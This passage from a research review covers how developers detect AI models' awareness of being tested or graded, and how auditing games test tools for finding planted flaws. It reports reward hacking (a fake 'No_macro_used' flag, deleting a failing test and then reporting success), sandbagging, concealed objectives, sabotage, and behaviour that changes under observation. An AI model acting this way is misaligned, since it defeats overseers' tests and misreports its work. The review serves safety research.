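Of the turns, 83.0% showed neither verbalized nor unverbalized awareness of being tested, 9.4% were ambiguous, and 7.6% showed awareness, mostly unverbalized. As a control, the researchers did the same with 465 transcripts of real work in Claude Code. Only seven of about 2,700 turns, roughly 0.3%, showed unverbalized awareness, and none showed verbalized awareness.

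The gap suggests that the verbalizer picks up something more common in tests. But the control contains only coding sessions, while many of the audits involve dramatic scenarios. In one audit, the model worked as a shopping assistant for an illegal marketplace, and a user asked it to buy weapons-grade uranium. The model refused, and its reasoning discussed nuclear proliferation without mentioning a test. The verbalizer's descriptions, however, mentioned a "safety evaluation context with escalating user manipulation." Because the verbalizer is a trained copy of the model, it might infer from the uranium that this is a test even if the original model had not. The control can't rule this out, because a coding session about a broken login page offers no similar cue. Anthropic acknowledges that false signs of awareness could be more common in high-stakes real use than in its control.

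For the second measurement, a probe, the researchers wrote pairs of prompts that described the same situation, with only one prompt in each pair explicitly calling it a test. They then took the difference between the mean activations for the two sets of prompts. The probe was noisy and agreed only weakly with the verbalizer. Some transcripts set off both, which made the researchers more confident about those cases, but the weak overall agreement means that at least one of the tools often misses awareness, reports it wrongly, or measures something else.

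With Mythos 5, Anthropic compared the methods more systematically. It used probes, a verbalizer, and a follow-up question asking the model how likely it was that the transcript came from a test. The researchers measured each method by its AUC, which is how often a random test transcript scored higher than a random transcript from real use. An AUC of 0.5 is equivalent to guessing, and 1 is perfect separation. For example, if three test transcripts score 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4 and two real ones score 0.5 and 0.2, the test transcript scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUC is 0.83.

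All the measures rose with another model's rating of how suspicious a scenario looked, which is some evidence that they track something real, but they correlated only weakly with one another. The probes and the verbalizer differed most on tests built from real Claude Code sessions. The probes gave similar readings for these tests and for ordinary use, while the verbalizer and the follow-up question distinguished the two.

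The measures also conflicted on Sonnet 5. Anthropic found that the probes could not distinguish tests built from real sessions from the real sessions, while the follow-up question could. For invented tasks in a real coding environment, the follow-up question failed instead. A team that wanted to fix its least realistic tests would therefore choose different ones depending on the measure it used. Anthropic suggests that awareness may have several aspects, or that the measures may be noisy. Using several measures would make sense in the first case, but in the second, none of them would deserve much trust.

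### Suppressing awareness and running the tests again

Detecting that a model is aware of being tested doesn't show that the awareness changes its behavior. In most of the Mythos Preview audits with signs of awareness, the model might have behaved just as well without it. Anthropic saw no obvious difference in alignment scores between the scenarios that evoked the most unverbalized awareness and the rest.

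A more direct approach is to weaken the internal signal by steering the model away from a direction associated with being tested, then run the test again. If bad behaviour becomes more common, the model's awareness of being tested may have been suppressing it.

Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* described an early version of this experiment in 2025. The researchers used 100 prompts that gave the model a chance to misbehave. Sonnet 4.5 mentioned being tested in over 80% of its responses and never misbehaved. The researchers then suppressed 14 directions, one at a time. Ten were SAE features with labels such as "fake or suspicious content" and "living in a simulation or dream", and four came from pairs of contrasting prompts.

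Suppressing any of these directions made the model mention testing less. Suppressing some of them also made it misbehave, in at most 8–9% of cases, though for most directions the rate was between 0% and 5%. The researchers repeated the procedure with ten random SAE features at the same strength. These reduced mentions of testing by a smaller amount and caused no misaligned actions, so the result was not just an effect of pushing the model hard in any direction.

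Suppression raised misbehaviour from zero to a few percent on 50 prompts about sabotaging research, but misbehaviour stayed at zero on a test about financial crimes. An earlier snapshot of Sonnet 4.5 was more sensitive to suppression. With some directions suppressed, it misbehaved more often than the older Claude Sonnet 4 did without steering. Anthropic concluded that awareness of being tested explained some, but not all, of the improvement during training.

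Nobody knew how Sonnet 4.5 would have behaved if it had believed the situations were real, so there was no correct answer to compare the steered model with. Hua and colleagues (2026) built a model whose correct behaviour was known. According to Donnelly and colleagues, the team trained it to write Python type hints, which are optional labels for the kind of data a program handles, during evaluations but not in deployment. The model also treated any interaction with a fictional evaluation company as a test. Steering it towards deployment reduced its use of type hints, as expected if steering can make a model act as though it were in use. But this model's awareness of tests is probably easier to suppress than awareness that emerges during ordinary training, because it had a trained trigger for recognising tests and only a single harmless habit depended on that trigger.

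Anthropic used three directions for Mythos Preview: being tested, being monitored, and behaving differently when observed. It applied them at every layer with a strength of 0.1, where 1 equals the average length of an activation in the middle layer. This was roughly the highest strength that did not produce garbled text. Anthropic built control vectors in the same way from irrelevant sentence pairs, such as a train arriving at a station and a train leaving it.

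Suppression made the model mention testing less and behave moderately worse. Cooperation with users who wanted to do harm increased most. Deception rose slightly, but no transcript scored above 4 out of 10 for it. The random controls had smaller or statistically insignificant effects. Even when steered, Mythos Preview misbehaved less than Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 did without steering. This is moderately reassuring, though the experiment used an early version of the model.

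The results for Mythos 5 are harder to interpret. Anthropic steered the model at a tenth of the earlier strength in 200 scenarios, chosen partly because the model often mentioned testing in them. Only the direction for behaving differently when observed clearly reduced mentions of testing and increased misbehaviour. The direction for being tested had no effect beyond the noise in the controls. Some of the five control vectors, including one about trains, changed misbehaviour about as much as the most effective direction did, so much of the increase could come from steering the model at all, whatever the vector represents.

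### Awareness of being graded

Awareness also matters during training. In reinforcement learning, a model that recognises how the grader works can learn to produce what the grader rewards instead of doing the task, and its written reasoning may not show this.

In one training task, Mythos Preview had to avoid macros, small scripts that automate steps in a document. It used them anyway and set a variable called "No_macro_used" to true at the top of its program, though nothing in the program used that variable. The verbalizer's descriptions referred to a trick to mislead automated checks, although the model's text never mentioned a grader. In another task, the model deleted a test file that its changes had broken, then reported success without mentioning the deletion. The verbalizer's descriptions referred to grading for about 10% of the tokens.

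Anthropic did not test whether the internal signal caused either action. In the second case, the SAE also showed no sign of grader awareness, although a feature for knowingly breaking rules was active. The company was inclined to trust the verbalizer and suspected that its SAE was too small to have learned the right feature. That may be true, but the evidence of grader awareness in that case still comes from only one tool. A reviewer could also have found the false variable and the missing file by reading the code.

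Anthropic measured how often Mythos 5 showed unverbalized awareness of a grader in coding transcripts. It sampled 50 tokens from each transcript, had the verbalizer describe them, and used another model to judge whether the transcript showed this awareness. The judge also separated *nominal* awareness, where the model only represents that a grader exists, from *exploitative* awareness, where it considers how to satisfy the grader. Anthropic had already sorted its training environments by how easily a model could exploit their graders.

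Nominal and exploitative awareness were both considerably more common in the environments that were easier to exploit, and exploitative awareness appeared almost nowhere else. Probes gave broadly the same result. Awareness also rose during training in the more exploitable environments, and nominal awareness rose more. A language model that searched the written reasoning for references to nonexistent instructions also detected the rise, but it flagged far fewer transcripts than the verbalizer did.

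The researchers then suppressed directions for grader awareness. The model became less likely to describe minor choices as judgement calls, draw attention to its own good conduct, or announce that it had followed instructions. Its reward for behaviour also fell. The internal signal therefore probably affected how the model presented its work, but the researchers saw no large effect on how it solved the tasks and no egregious increase in misaligned tendencies.

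In a further experiment, the researchers rewrote training prompts to look more like real use. This made the same habits less common but reduced grader awareness only modestly, so other features of the prompts must also have contributed to the habits.

Anthropic made no change to training in direct response to these concerns. The finding is still useful because it confirms which environments encourage a model to please its grader, which a developer would want to repair. But the company had already identified the risky environments from their prompts and objectives, so the white-box work mostly confirmed what it suspected.

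### A model organism with hidden awareness

All these studies have the same weakness. Nobody knows in which transcripts the model really recognised a test. Donnelly and colleagues tried to solve this with a *model organism*, a model trained to have a known property so that researchers can check detection methods against it. Their model prints the section sign (§) in its answer when it recognises an evaluation, but they trained it not to discuss the evaluation in its reasoning.

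They started with Qwen3.5-27B, an open-weight model, and trained it in two phases:

1. They generated 164,470 documents about a fictional company whose models print § whenever they believe someone is evaluating them. After training on these documents, the model adopted the habit, especially when a system prompt said that it was one of the fictional company's models. However, it also reasoned at length about whether it was in a test.
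2. They collected responses with the right behaviour, meaning § on benchmark questions and no § in ordinary conversations. Another model edited the talk of evaluation out of the reasoning. Supervised fine-tuning and preference optimization then taught the model to prefer the edited versions. Extra pairs, in which the rejected response got the sign wrong, reinforced the habit.

How often the model printed the sign depended strongly on what it was told about its situation. On HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, the sign appeared in 5.0% of answers normally and in 94.3% when the system prompt said this was an evaluation. When the prompt said it was not, the rate dropped below 1% on every dataset where the researchers tried this. On the multiple-choice exam MMLU, the model printed § 99.7% of the time without being told anything about an evaluation. Open discussion of testing fell to almost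 nothing except on the capability benchmarks, where it remained at up to 20%.

The researchers then tried to predict from the activations whether § would appear. They compared ten probes, 22 versions of a *Jacobian Lens*, and an Activation Oracle, the type of verbalizer that answers questions. The Jacobian Lens estimates which words an activation would make the model more likely to say, by replacing the remaining layers with their average linear effect. A high score for words about evaluation would indicate awareness of being tested. The researchers built all the tools on the original Qwen model, so none had been trained on the meaning of §. They took the readings before § appeared.

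The table gives AUCs for the best version of each method, measured just before the model starts to reason.

| Test material | Probe | Jacobian Lens | Activation Oracle |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildChat (real user conversations) | 0.794 | 0.821 | 0.562 |
| BBH (difficult reasoning tasks) | 0.850 | 0.777 | 0.716 |
| EvalAwareBench (tests of awareness) | 0.512 | 0.657 | 0.702 |
| Triggers (tests of awareness) | 0.527 | 0.516 | 0.517 |
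| Median | 0.661 | 0.717 | 0.632 |

No method beat guessing by a clear margin on all four. The medians also overstate the methods' performance, because each column shows the best of several versions. Probes built from contrasting prompts, including one from Anthropic, had medians between 0.45 and 0.56. The Activation Oracle performed little better than the model it was built from, which reached 0.580 without the extra training when the researchers picked its best version the same way. Even the good results on BBH need caution, because the first word of the prompt alone predicted the sign with an AUC of 0.973.

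Donnelly and colleagues call this an easy setting, because the model relies on obvious cues and expresses its awareness through a visible sign. On that view, the tools should do worse on awareness that the model doesn't express. But the experiment also put the tools at a disadvantage in some respects. The model had changed since the researchers built the tools, and the tools had to predict a recognition that might come only later in the reasoning. The study did not include the natural language autoencoders that Anthropic used for its recent measurements. The model also mostly recognises exam-style questions, while the audits of Mythos Preview concern suspicious situations. The sign correlated with the original model's remarks about test questions (0.42) but not with its remarks about a user's intent to test it (−0.09).

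After this result, though, a developer who reports awareness of testing in 7.6% of turns should have to show that the tool can detect such awareness in a model known to have it.

### Does suppression reproduce behaviour in real use?

The suppression experiments indicate how a model would behave in real use only if steering removes most of its awareness of being tested and changes little else. If some awareness remains, the experiments underestimate how badly the model would behave. They may overestimate it if steering also damages the model's judgement.

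Suppose a model recognises every test and never misbehaves when it does, but misbehaves in 10% of situations it believes are real. If steering removes its awareness in only 40% of tests, it will misbehave in 4% of all tests. A developer who takes 4% as the rate in real use will underestimate that rate by more than half.

Steering may leave much of a model's awareness of testing in place. In *Claude Opus 4.6*, a commentary on that model's system card, Zvi Mowshowitz notes that steering reduced what the model said about testing but often had little effect on its unverbalized awareness. In the model organism, Donnelly and colleagues found that steering towards deployment lowered the rate of § on HarmBench from 5.0% to 0.2%, but on MMLU only from 99.7% to 90.6%. A sentence in the system prompt telling the model that it was not being evaluated cut the MMLU rate to 0.1%. Their steering direction,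 taken from Hua and colleagues, worked better than the alternatives, although its median AUC as a detector was only 0.485. A direction can therefore influence awareness without measuring it well, and a small change in behaviour after steering may only mean that the steering was too weak.

Steering also appears to change more than the model's awareness of being tested. In one Sonnet 4.5 test, the unsteered model refused to delete incriminating files and never mentioned a test. When steered to suppress that awareness, it deleted them without discussing whether it should. Anthropic notes that unstated awareness may have influenced the refusal, but also that steering may have impaired the model's reasoning. One of the vectors, which contrasts a test with a conversation, may also make the model friendlier and more talkative. Anthropic's experiments with later models support this.

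The strongest evidence that suppressing the awareness features does more than damage the model comes from its behaviour without steering. Anthropic took 1,000 responses from an early snapshot of Sonnet 4.5 and looked at those that did not mention testing. The awareness features predicted which of these were misaligned, though only slightly better than chance. Steering could not have caused this result because none was used.

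Even perfect suppression might remove something that the model would use in real situations. When Anthropic suppressed Opus 4.6's awareness of being tested, the model cooperated more with misuse. Anthropic, as quoted by Mowshowitz, gives two possible explanations. The first is that the model would cooperate more in real use than in tests. The second is that the model recognises misuse partly by considering whether a request is a test, and would do this with real users too. In that case, suppressing the awareness removes a normal safeguard. Mowshowitz responds that this should not be very hard to test.

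The type of awareness also matters. *Not All Eval-Awareness is Equal* separates reasoning in which a model believes someone is testing its ability to follow instructions from reasoning in which it believes they are testing its boundaries. In experiments on Qwen3-32B, the model complied with requests 24 to 46 percentage points more often in the first case. Suppressing both types together could therefore produce an average that hides two opposite effects.

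A developer can avoid much of this uncertainty by making tests harder to recognise. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has built a tool to do this by simulating realistic deployment environments. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* finds that awareness depends more on whether the task is plausible than on how realistic the scenario is, and that removing certain instructions from the system prompt eliminates awareness even in capable models. Internal readings could help by showing which tests need work, which is easier than estimating a rate of misbehaviour. Anthropic took its probe and follow-up results for Sonnet 5 as a sign that building scenarios from real transcripts makes them more realistic.

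But some scenarios look suspicious however carefully they are designed, such as one where the model finds another AI system sabotaging its developer. Anthropic points out that the model might suspect a real case of being a test too, in which case its suspicion during the test would have little effect on how well the test predicts its real behavior. If the model would instead believe the real case, the test could be badly misleading. Anthropic cannot yet tell which is true because it has no reliable source of transcripts from real situations with comparable stakes.

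## Do internal tools help auditors find problems planted in a model?

The model that prints a section sign gives researchers a known right answer about one narrow property, and an *auditing game* gives them one for a whole investigation. A red team trains a flaw into a model, and a blue team of auditors gets some form of access to the model and has to work out what is wrong with it. Because the red team knows the answer, it can tell what the auditors missed, which nobody can do for an ordinary model.

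### A model that flatters its grader

The best-known game comes from *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, 2025). The planted flaw concerns *reward models*, which learn to predict the responses people prefer and then act as graders in reinforcement learning. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, who reused the game, describe how the training worked in a version built on Claude Haiku 3.5:

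1. The model trained on invented documents about a fictional Oxford study, which listed 52 biases that all reward models supposedly share. Some are harmless, such as a liking for chocolate in recipes. Others are not, such as a dislike of advice to see a doctor.
2. Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning then taught the model to act on 47 of these biases and to hide that it was doing so.

A user would notice only a series of seemingly unrelated oddities. To win, auditors had to work out that they all arose because the model does whatever it has learned will get high scores from reward models. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of four human teams succeeded.

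Four teams are too few to compare tools, and people can play only once because they know the answer afterwards. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025) therefore replaced the human teams with an AI agent, which can start over repeatedly with different tools. The agent could chat with the model, search the model's training data by meaning, and use interpretability tools. It won 13% of the time. It tended to fixate on its first idea, and pooling the findings of many parallel runs raised the rate to 42%. These rates may be inflated, because Anthropic also used the game to develop the agent.

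Anthropic found that both the interpretability tools and the data search were key to winning. But Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that the agent could win with an SAE trained on the same data as the model, including the documents about the fictional study, and failed with one trained without those documents. The SAE may therefore have been little more than a complicated way of searching the data, which a developer can do directly.

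### How a natural language autoencoder learns

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested whether an auditor could find a planted problem without the training data. They used a natural language autoencoder (NLA), which consists of a verbalizer and a reconstructor trained together. In the initial training, Claude Opus 4.5 reads snippets of text and lists what a language model would need to track to predict the next words. The verbalizer learns to produce this list from the activation at the end of the snippet, and the reconstructor learns to recover the activation from the list. During reinforcement learning, the verbalizer then writes several descriptions of each new activation and earns a higher reward for those that let the reconstructor recover the activation more accurately.

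Suppose guessing the average activation gives a squared error of 0.8, and two descriptions reduce it to 0.40 and 0.24. The first explains 1 − 0.40/0.8 = 0.5 of the variance and the second explains 0.7, so training favours the second.

Without the initial training, the text in some early runs became garbled even as reconstruction improved, because the two parts had developed a private code. To check for a subtler code in the finished NLAs, the researchers paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their points and translated them into French. Reconstruction became only slightly worse, so most of the information is in the ordinary meaning of the words.

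### Playing the game with an NLA

The researchers chose Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the new auditor because it did not know about the original game. They trained the NLA and a new SAE on generic text only. Anthropic reports that auditors with the NLA, but without the training data, found the hidden motivation 12–15% of the time. Without the NLA, they found it less than 3% of the time, even with other interpretability tools.

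In a typical success, the agent got the model to add chocolate to a recipe and ran the verbalizer over the response. The verbalizer's output described the behaviour as an instance of known reward-model biases. The SAE had a feature for chocolate in recipes but none for the idea that connects this behaviour to the model's other oddities.

Access to training data made the NLA less important. Agents that could search only the pretraining data often typed something like "reward model", found the fictional study almost immediately, and gained nothing from the NLA. Agents that could search all the training data did worse, because they assumed the problem came from post-training and mostly searched there, but the NLA did help them.

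The NLA raised the auditor's success rate from under 3% to 12–15%, a real advance, but the auditor still failed at least 85% of the time. The NLA also had an advantage, because the researchers trained it on a layer where earlier work had already found a feature for reward-model bias. NLAs trained on a later layer, two thirds of the way through the model, mentioned individual biases but never reward models. An auditor facing an unfamiliar model would not know which layer to choose.

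The other advantage is that the verbalizer starts as a copy of the flawed model, so its own weights contain the fictional study. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues think NLA training draws out this knowledge. If so, parts of the descriptions may come from the verbalizer's weights rather than the activation. Those parts would still be useful clues for an auditor, but they would be weaker evidence of what the model was computing at that moment.

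### What NLAs get wrong

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked NLA descriptions of ordinary texts and found false claims at a substantial rate, like the white jacket that one NLA invented for a couplet about a rabbit. More training did not reduce the rate. Most false claims were at least related to the text. For example, one description of a passage about Korean historical records named a particular chronicle that the passage never mentioned. Deleting a true claim usually harmed the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but the difference was too noisy to use for checking single claims.

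In *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, Šekrst and Geld (2026) argue that the training goal is at fault. A description can contain enough information to identify an activation and still be wrong about what the activation does, much as a shelf mark identifies a library book without describing its plot. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) cites evidence for this from Chalnev, who independently developed a similar method. Chalnev's descriptions identified the right activation among 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time, but linear probes were better at classifying the same activations.

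NLAs can still be useful for audits despite this objection, because an auditor can test a hypothesis from an unreliable source by other means. But good reconstruction doesn't show that a particular claim about the model's motives is true. Testing such claims directly is hard. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes clerical tasks that a Qwen model could not complete because a tool was broken. The researchers kept the cases where the model made up a result without disclosing it, then looked in the NLA descriptions for signs that the model internally represented the result as false. Some descriptions contained phrases such as "mock license records", but the scores varied so much with the random seed that the researchers did not use this test to compare NLAs.

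### AuditBench

Testing tools on a single planted flaw can't show which ones work in general. AuditBench has 14 planted flaws, including flattery, made-up citations, hard-coded answers to programming tests, and a hidden preference for Russia's geopolitical interests. Sheshadri and colleagues planted each one in Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model, using either conversations that demonstrate the behaviour or 40,000 invented documents that describe it. They then trained the models not to confess. One method used only examples of evasive answers, while a tougher one also used confessions as examples of what to avoid. Combining the two planting methods with the two concealment methods gives four models for each behaviour, or 56 in all. After the tougher training, the models confessed in response to only about 1–2% of test prompts.

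The auditor was an agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5. It could always chat with the model, and each set-up added one tool. At the end of each run, the agent made ten guesses, and the run succeeded if any of them was right. Each set-up had 16 runs per model, or 896 in total.

The most successful tools were black-box techniques that go beyond ordinary chat. In *prefilling*, the auditor writes the start of the model's answer and the model continues it. In *user sampling*, the model writes the user's next message instead of its own. In *text completion*, the model continues raw text without the chat format. In the scaffolded versions of these tools, another model writes up to 100 varied prompts at a time, and the agent receives all the results.

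| Tool added to ordinary chat | Runs that found the behaviour |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Scaffolded text completion | 58.0% |
| Scaffolded user sampling | 53.2% |
| Scaffolded prefilling | 51.6% |
| The same three tools without scaffolding | 34.5–35.0% |
| Results from Petri, an automated behavioural tester | 30.9% |
| Steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

Five white-box tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the easiest models, which had learned their flaw from documents and had the milder concealment training. On models with the tougher concealment training, the tools lowered the rate by 3.5 to 3.8 percentage points. Activation Oracles, the verbalizers that answer questions, were among the best of these tools, while SAEs helped little.

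The SAE did help in one case, with a model that had learned to be sceptical of AI regulation. On the version that was easiest to audit, the agent discovered this scepticism in only 1 of 16 runs by chatting. It succeeded in 8 runs with the SAE, where it used features about AI governance to find the right subject. But it succeeded in 14 runs with Activation Oracles and 15 with scaffolded prefilling.

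### Why a good tool may not help an agent

Sheshadri and colleagues also tested the tools without an agent, by checking whether their output contained evidence of the planted behaviour. Some tools that did well on this test did not improve the agent's results. The researchers call this the *tool-to-agent gap*.

Sometimes the agent didn't use the tool. It never used plain text completion, for example, in two thirds of the runs that offered it. In other runs the tool was a distraction. Models steered towards honesty often reported faults they did not have, and the agent spent its time investigating these false reports.

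The agent also had trouble turning evidence into a hypothesis. For the model that hard-codes answers to programming tests, the SAE showed features about the input and output formats of programming contests. Someone who already knew about the hard-coding would see the connection, but the agent kept asking generic questions about puzzles and code. A test that checks only whether a tool's output contains a clue will therefore overstate the tool's value.

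The comparison with black-box tools is somewhat unfair. The SAE and the Activation Oracle supplied fixed readings from 50 generic prompts, so the agent could not use them to examine a suspicious answer, unlike agents with an NLA. The scaffolded tools accepted hints from the agent and used another model to write the prompts. Haiku 4.5 is also a small model, and Sheshadri and colleagues expect that more capable agents may need less scaffolding. The results are good evidence against giving an agent a long list of SAE features, but weaker evidence against internal tools in general.

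### Extracting a secret

In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) made the auditor's job easier by telling it what kind of secret to look for. One group of models gave hints about a word they were never to say. Another followed an encoded instruction without revealing it, and a third answered as if the user were a particular gender while denying any knowledge of the user's gender. The auditor, a smaller model, then tried to guess the secret from a transcript and the output of one tool.

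The white-box tools included SAEs and the *logit lens*, which applies the model's final output step to a middle layer to show which words the activations there favour. Many SAE features are active on almost any text, so the researchers ranked them with a formula that favours rare ones:

score = average activation × log(1/d)

d is the share of tokens on which the feature is active. A feature with an average activation of 5 that is active on half of tokens scores 5 × 0.69 ≈ 3.5. A feature with an average activation of 2 that is active on one token in a thousand scores 2 × 6.9 ≈ 13.8, so the auditor sees it first.

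In ordinary conversations, readings from inside the model clearly improved the auditor's guesses in most settings. When the auditor asked about the secret directly, black-box methods worked better. Starting the model's answer with words such as "My secret is:", or having it write the user's side of the conversation, succeeded over 90% of the time for the encoded instructions and the user's gender. The white-box tools did less well because a model can refuse to answer without using its secret, and then the activations may not contain it. An auditor with internal tools should therefore give the model a task that requires the hidden knowledge rather than ask about it directly.

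Almost every method failed when the auditor asked directly about the secret word. Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) later recovered the word for most of the models in *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*. They subtracted the original model's activations from those of the secret-keeping model and had a natural language autoencoder (NLA) describe the difference.

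### Do planted flaws resemble real ones?

An early version of the experiment by Cywiński and colleagues shows how a planted flaw can mislead researchers. They first trained the secret-word and gender models only on data connected with the secret, which biased the activations towards it and made white-box tools look unrealistically effective on the secret word. They then retrained the models with ten times as many unrelated conversations mixed in.

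AuditBench may have a milder form of the same problem. The flaws planted in its models come from short, narrow fine-tuning, which changes a small and readable part of a model's activations. A flaw that develops gradually over a long and varied training run could be more diffuse and harder to read.

Planted flaws can also be unusually hard to find if the red team tries to hide them. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), the blue team had to decide which of five models were *sandbagging*, or deliberately doing badly on a test of abilities. After 160 person-hours with transcripts, prompts and probes for deception, it had classified one model correctly. After another 80 hours, in which it could also train the models, it got two right, fewer than the average of 2.5 expected from random guessing.

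The probes correctly flagged one sandbagging model that the black-box methods missed. But they also flagged models that were not sandbagging, which the red team had given odd habits as decoys. The most effective method was to train each model on a single correct answer, which restored the sandbagging models' full abilities but sometimes improved the other models too. Taylor and colleagues note that a model trained directly to sandbag may be harder to catch than one that develops the habit by accident, because it doesn't need to reason about sandbagging in writing. But a model with its own reasons for sandbagging might adapt to the audit.

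When a model makes no effort to hide its flaw, auditors may not need internal tools. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three models to sabotage work at Anthropic and mixed them with two non-saboteurs. A researcher using an automated behavioural testing agent identified all five correctly within two hours. The agent alone caught only one saboteur, because its summaries and averages obscured the worst cases among about 2,100 transcripts. The researcher found those cases by reading the highest-scoring transcripts.

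The games also differ from real audits in what the auditor knows beforehand. In AuditBench, every model has a planted flaw, whereas the auditor of a new model doesn't know whether there is anything to find. Games that include models without planted flaws are more realistic in this respect. AuditBench also gives the agent ten guesses at the flaw, but ten guesses would be of limited use to a company deciding whether to release a model if nine of them were wrong.

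Some evidence comes from flaws that nobody planted. Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes ignored what its tools returned. In one test, the researchers rigged a calculator to return 492 when the right answer was 491, and the model reported 491 without mentioning the discrepancy. The NLA's descriptions suggested that the model had computed the answer before it called the tool and then relied on its own result. They referred to deception only as it gave the answer, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues doubt that it had planned to deceive. A separate analysis with SAE features supported this account. However, as with the replies in Russian, people had already noticed the behaviour, and the internal tools helped to explain it. It is unknown how many naturally arising flaws such tools would find or miss.

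### What access would outside auditors need?

Developers can use all of these methods on their own models, but outside auditors usually can't. Casper and colleagues wrote in January 2024 that, as far as the public knew, voluntary outside audits of leading systems had relied mainly on black-box access. Cywiński and colleagues described the situation in much the same way in 2025. The methods in these games need quite different kinds of access:

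| What the auditor can use | Methods this allows |
|---|---|
| Ordinary chat | Questioning the model |
| Raw text, including both sides of a conversation | Prefilling, user sampling, text completion |
| Activations | Probes, SAE features, logit lens |
| Weights, or permission to train copies | NLAs, retraining on correct answers |
| Training data | Searching for the source of a behaviour |

The most successful tools in AuditBench need only raw-text access, which a developer could grant without revealing anything about the model's internals. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* treats black-box access as the minimum for any audit and examines when an auditor needs more. The game with the hidden objective partly answers that question, since an NLA helped auditors who had no training data but was unnecessary for those who could search the right data. An outside auditor who can get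 only one kind of extra access might therefore do better to ask for the training data.

Casper and colleagues argue that auditors should ask for both black-box tests and evidence from a model's internals. Black-box tests can show that a flaw exists but can't rule one out, because nobody can try every input. They give the example of a model that might flatter users by matching their politics. If no classifier could tell from the model's activations whether a user was conservative or liberal, that would be stronger evidence against this kind of flattery than any number of sample conversations. The argument is sound in principle, though a classifier can also fail because the information is there in a form it can't read.

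Developers worry that wider access would leak their models. Casper and colleagues propose letting auditors run their own methods on the developer's servers without being able to copy the weights. This access still needs care, because some internal numbers, such as the products of weights and activations, might let someone reconstruct the weights. Auditors could first develop their tests on a mock version of the model. Alternatively, auditors could work on site, as nuclear inspectors do, under confidentiality and independence rules like those in financial auditing.

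Even with secure access, auditors would still need enough computing power to train the tools. Reinforcement learning for an NLA on Gemma 3 27B, a mid-sized open-weight model, took a day and a half on 16 high-end processors. The largest commercial models would require far more computing power than that, and few outside auditors have it. A developer could lend them an NLA it had already trained, but the auditors would then depend on the company they were auditing for the tool as well as the model.

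## Do these methods beat simpler alternatives?

An internal tool is worth using only if simpler methods do worse. These simpler methods, known as *baselines*, include changing the prompt, fine-tuning the model, and having a person or another language model read the outputs. A linear probe is also a baseline for SAEs and verbalizers, because it uses the same activations but is much simpler. AuditBench compared internal tools with baselines, and the most successful tools were black-box prompting techniques, which don't use the model's internals.

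A weak baseline can make almost any method look good. *takeaways from our recent work on sae probing* is an informal account of one research project. The researchers wanted SAEs to outperform simpler methods, but they repeatedly found promising gains that disappeared when they looked harder for a strong baseline.

### The negative results of early 2025

That project tested whether SAE features are useful inputs for classifiers. If the features correspond to real concepts, a classifier that uses a few of them should need fewer examples than one that uses thousands of raw activations, and coincidental patterns in the training data should mislead it less. For *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) collected 113 datasets for yes-or-no classification tasks, such as telling whether a headline ran on the front page or whether a sentence is grammatical. They ran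 Gemma 2 9B, an open-weight model from Google, on the texts. For each dataset, they picked the 16 or 128 SAE features whose average activation differed most between the two classes and fitted a linear classifier to them. They compared this with five standard methods applied to the raw activations, including an ordinary linear probe.

With so many methods, some SAE classifier will do best on some dataset by luck. The researchers therefore chose a method for each dataset as an engineer would, by its score on validation data, and only then measured its score on test data. They did this with and without SAE classifiers among the options. With plenty of balanced data, they picked an SAE classifier for 14 of the 113 datasets, and including SAE classifiers slightly lowered the average test score.

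SAEs should help more when the data is poor, so the researchers degraded it in four ways. They cut the training set to as few as two examples, reduced one class to as little as 5% of the data, flipped up to half of the labels, and changed the test texts, for instance by translating them. SAEs brought no meaningful average improvement in any of these conditions. One feature shows why they failed on changed texts. It detected mentions of living rooms in English sentences with an AUC of 0.99, where 0.5 is guessing. When the researchers translated the sentences into French, the AUC dropped to 0.64, because the feature responded to the English words more than to the idea.

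The study also shows how much a result can depend on the baseline. SAE classifiers that used only the last token of each text beat the baselines on 2.2% of datasets. Using each feature's strongest activation anywhere in the text raised this to 19.6%, but the baselines still used only the last token. When the researchers added a baseline probe that could also draw on the whole text, the SAEs' share of wins fell to 8.7%.

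Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*, compared methods for steering as well as detection. They took 500 concepts for each of four layers in two Gemma models, and had a language model write 144 training examples per concept. For steering, another language model scored each response from 0 to 2 on whether it included the concept (c), followed the instruction (i) and read fluently (f). The overall score is the harmonic mean:

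score = 3 / (1/c + 1/i + 1/f)

A response with c = 1 and full marks on the other two scores gets 3/(1 + 0.5 + 0.5) = 1.5. If any of the three scores is zero, the total is zero, so a model that writes fluently about the Golden Gate Bridge when asked for a cake recipe gets zero.

| Method | Detection (AUC) | Steering (0–2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting a language model | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA (fine-tuning a small add-on to the weights) | – | 0.615 |
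| ReFT-r1 (one direction trained to detect and steer) | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| SAE feature, chosen by its label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE feature, chosen with the training examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Counting words | 0.914 | – |

Prompting was clearly the best method for steering, while simple directions in the activations were at least as good as prompting for detection. The linear probe was among the best methods for detection but among the worst for steering, so a direction that reveals a concept can be nearly useless for controlling it. The detection scores need some caution because a classifier that only counted words reached 0.914, which suggests that the vocabulary of the invented texts revealed the concepts.

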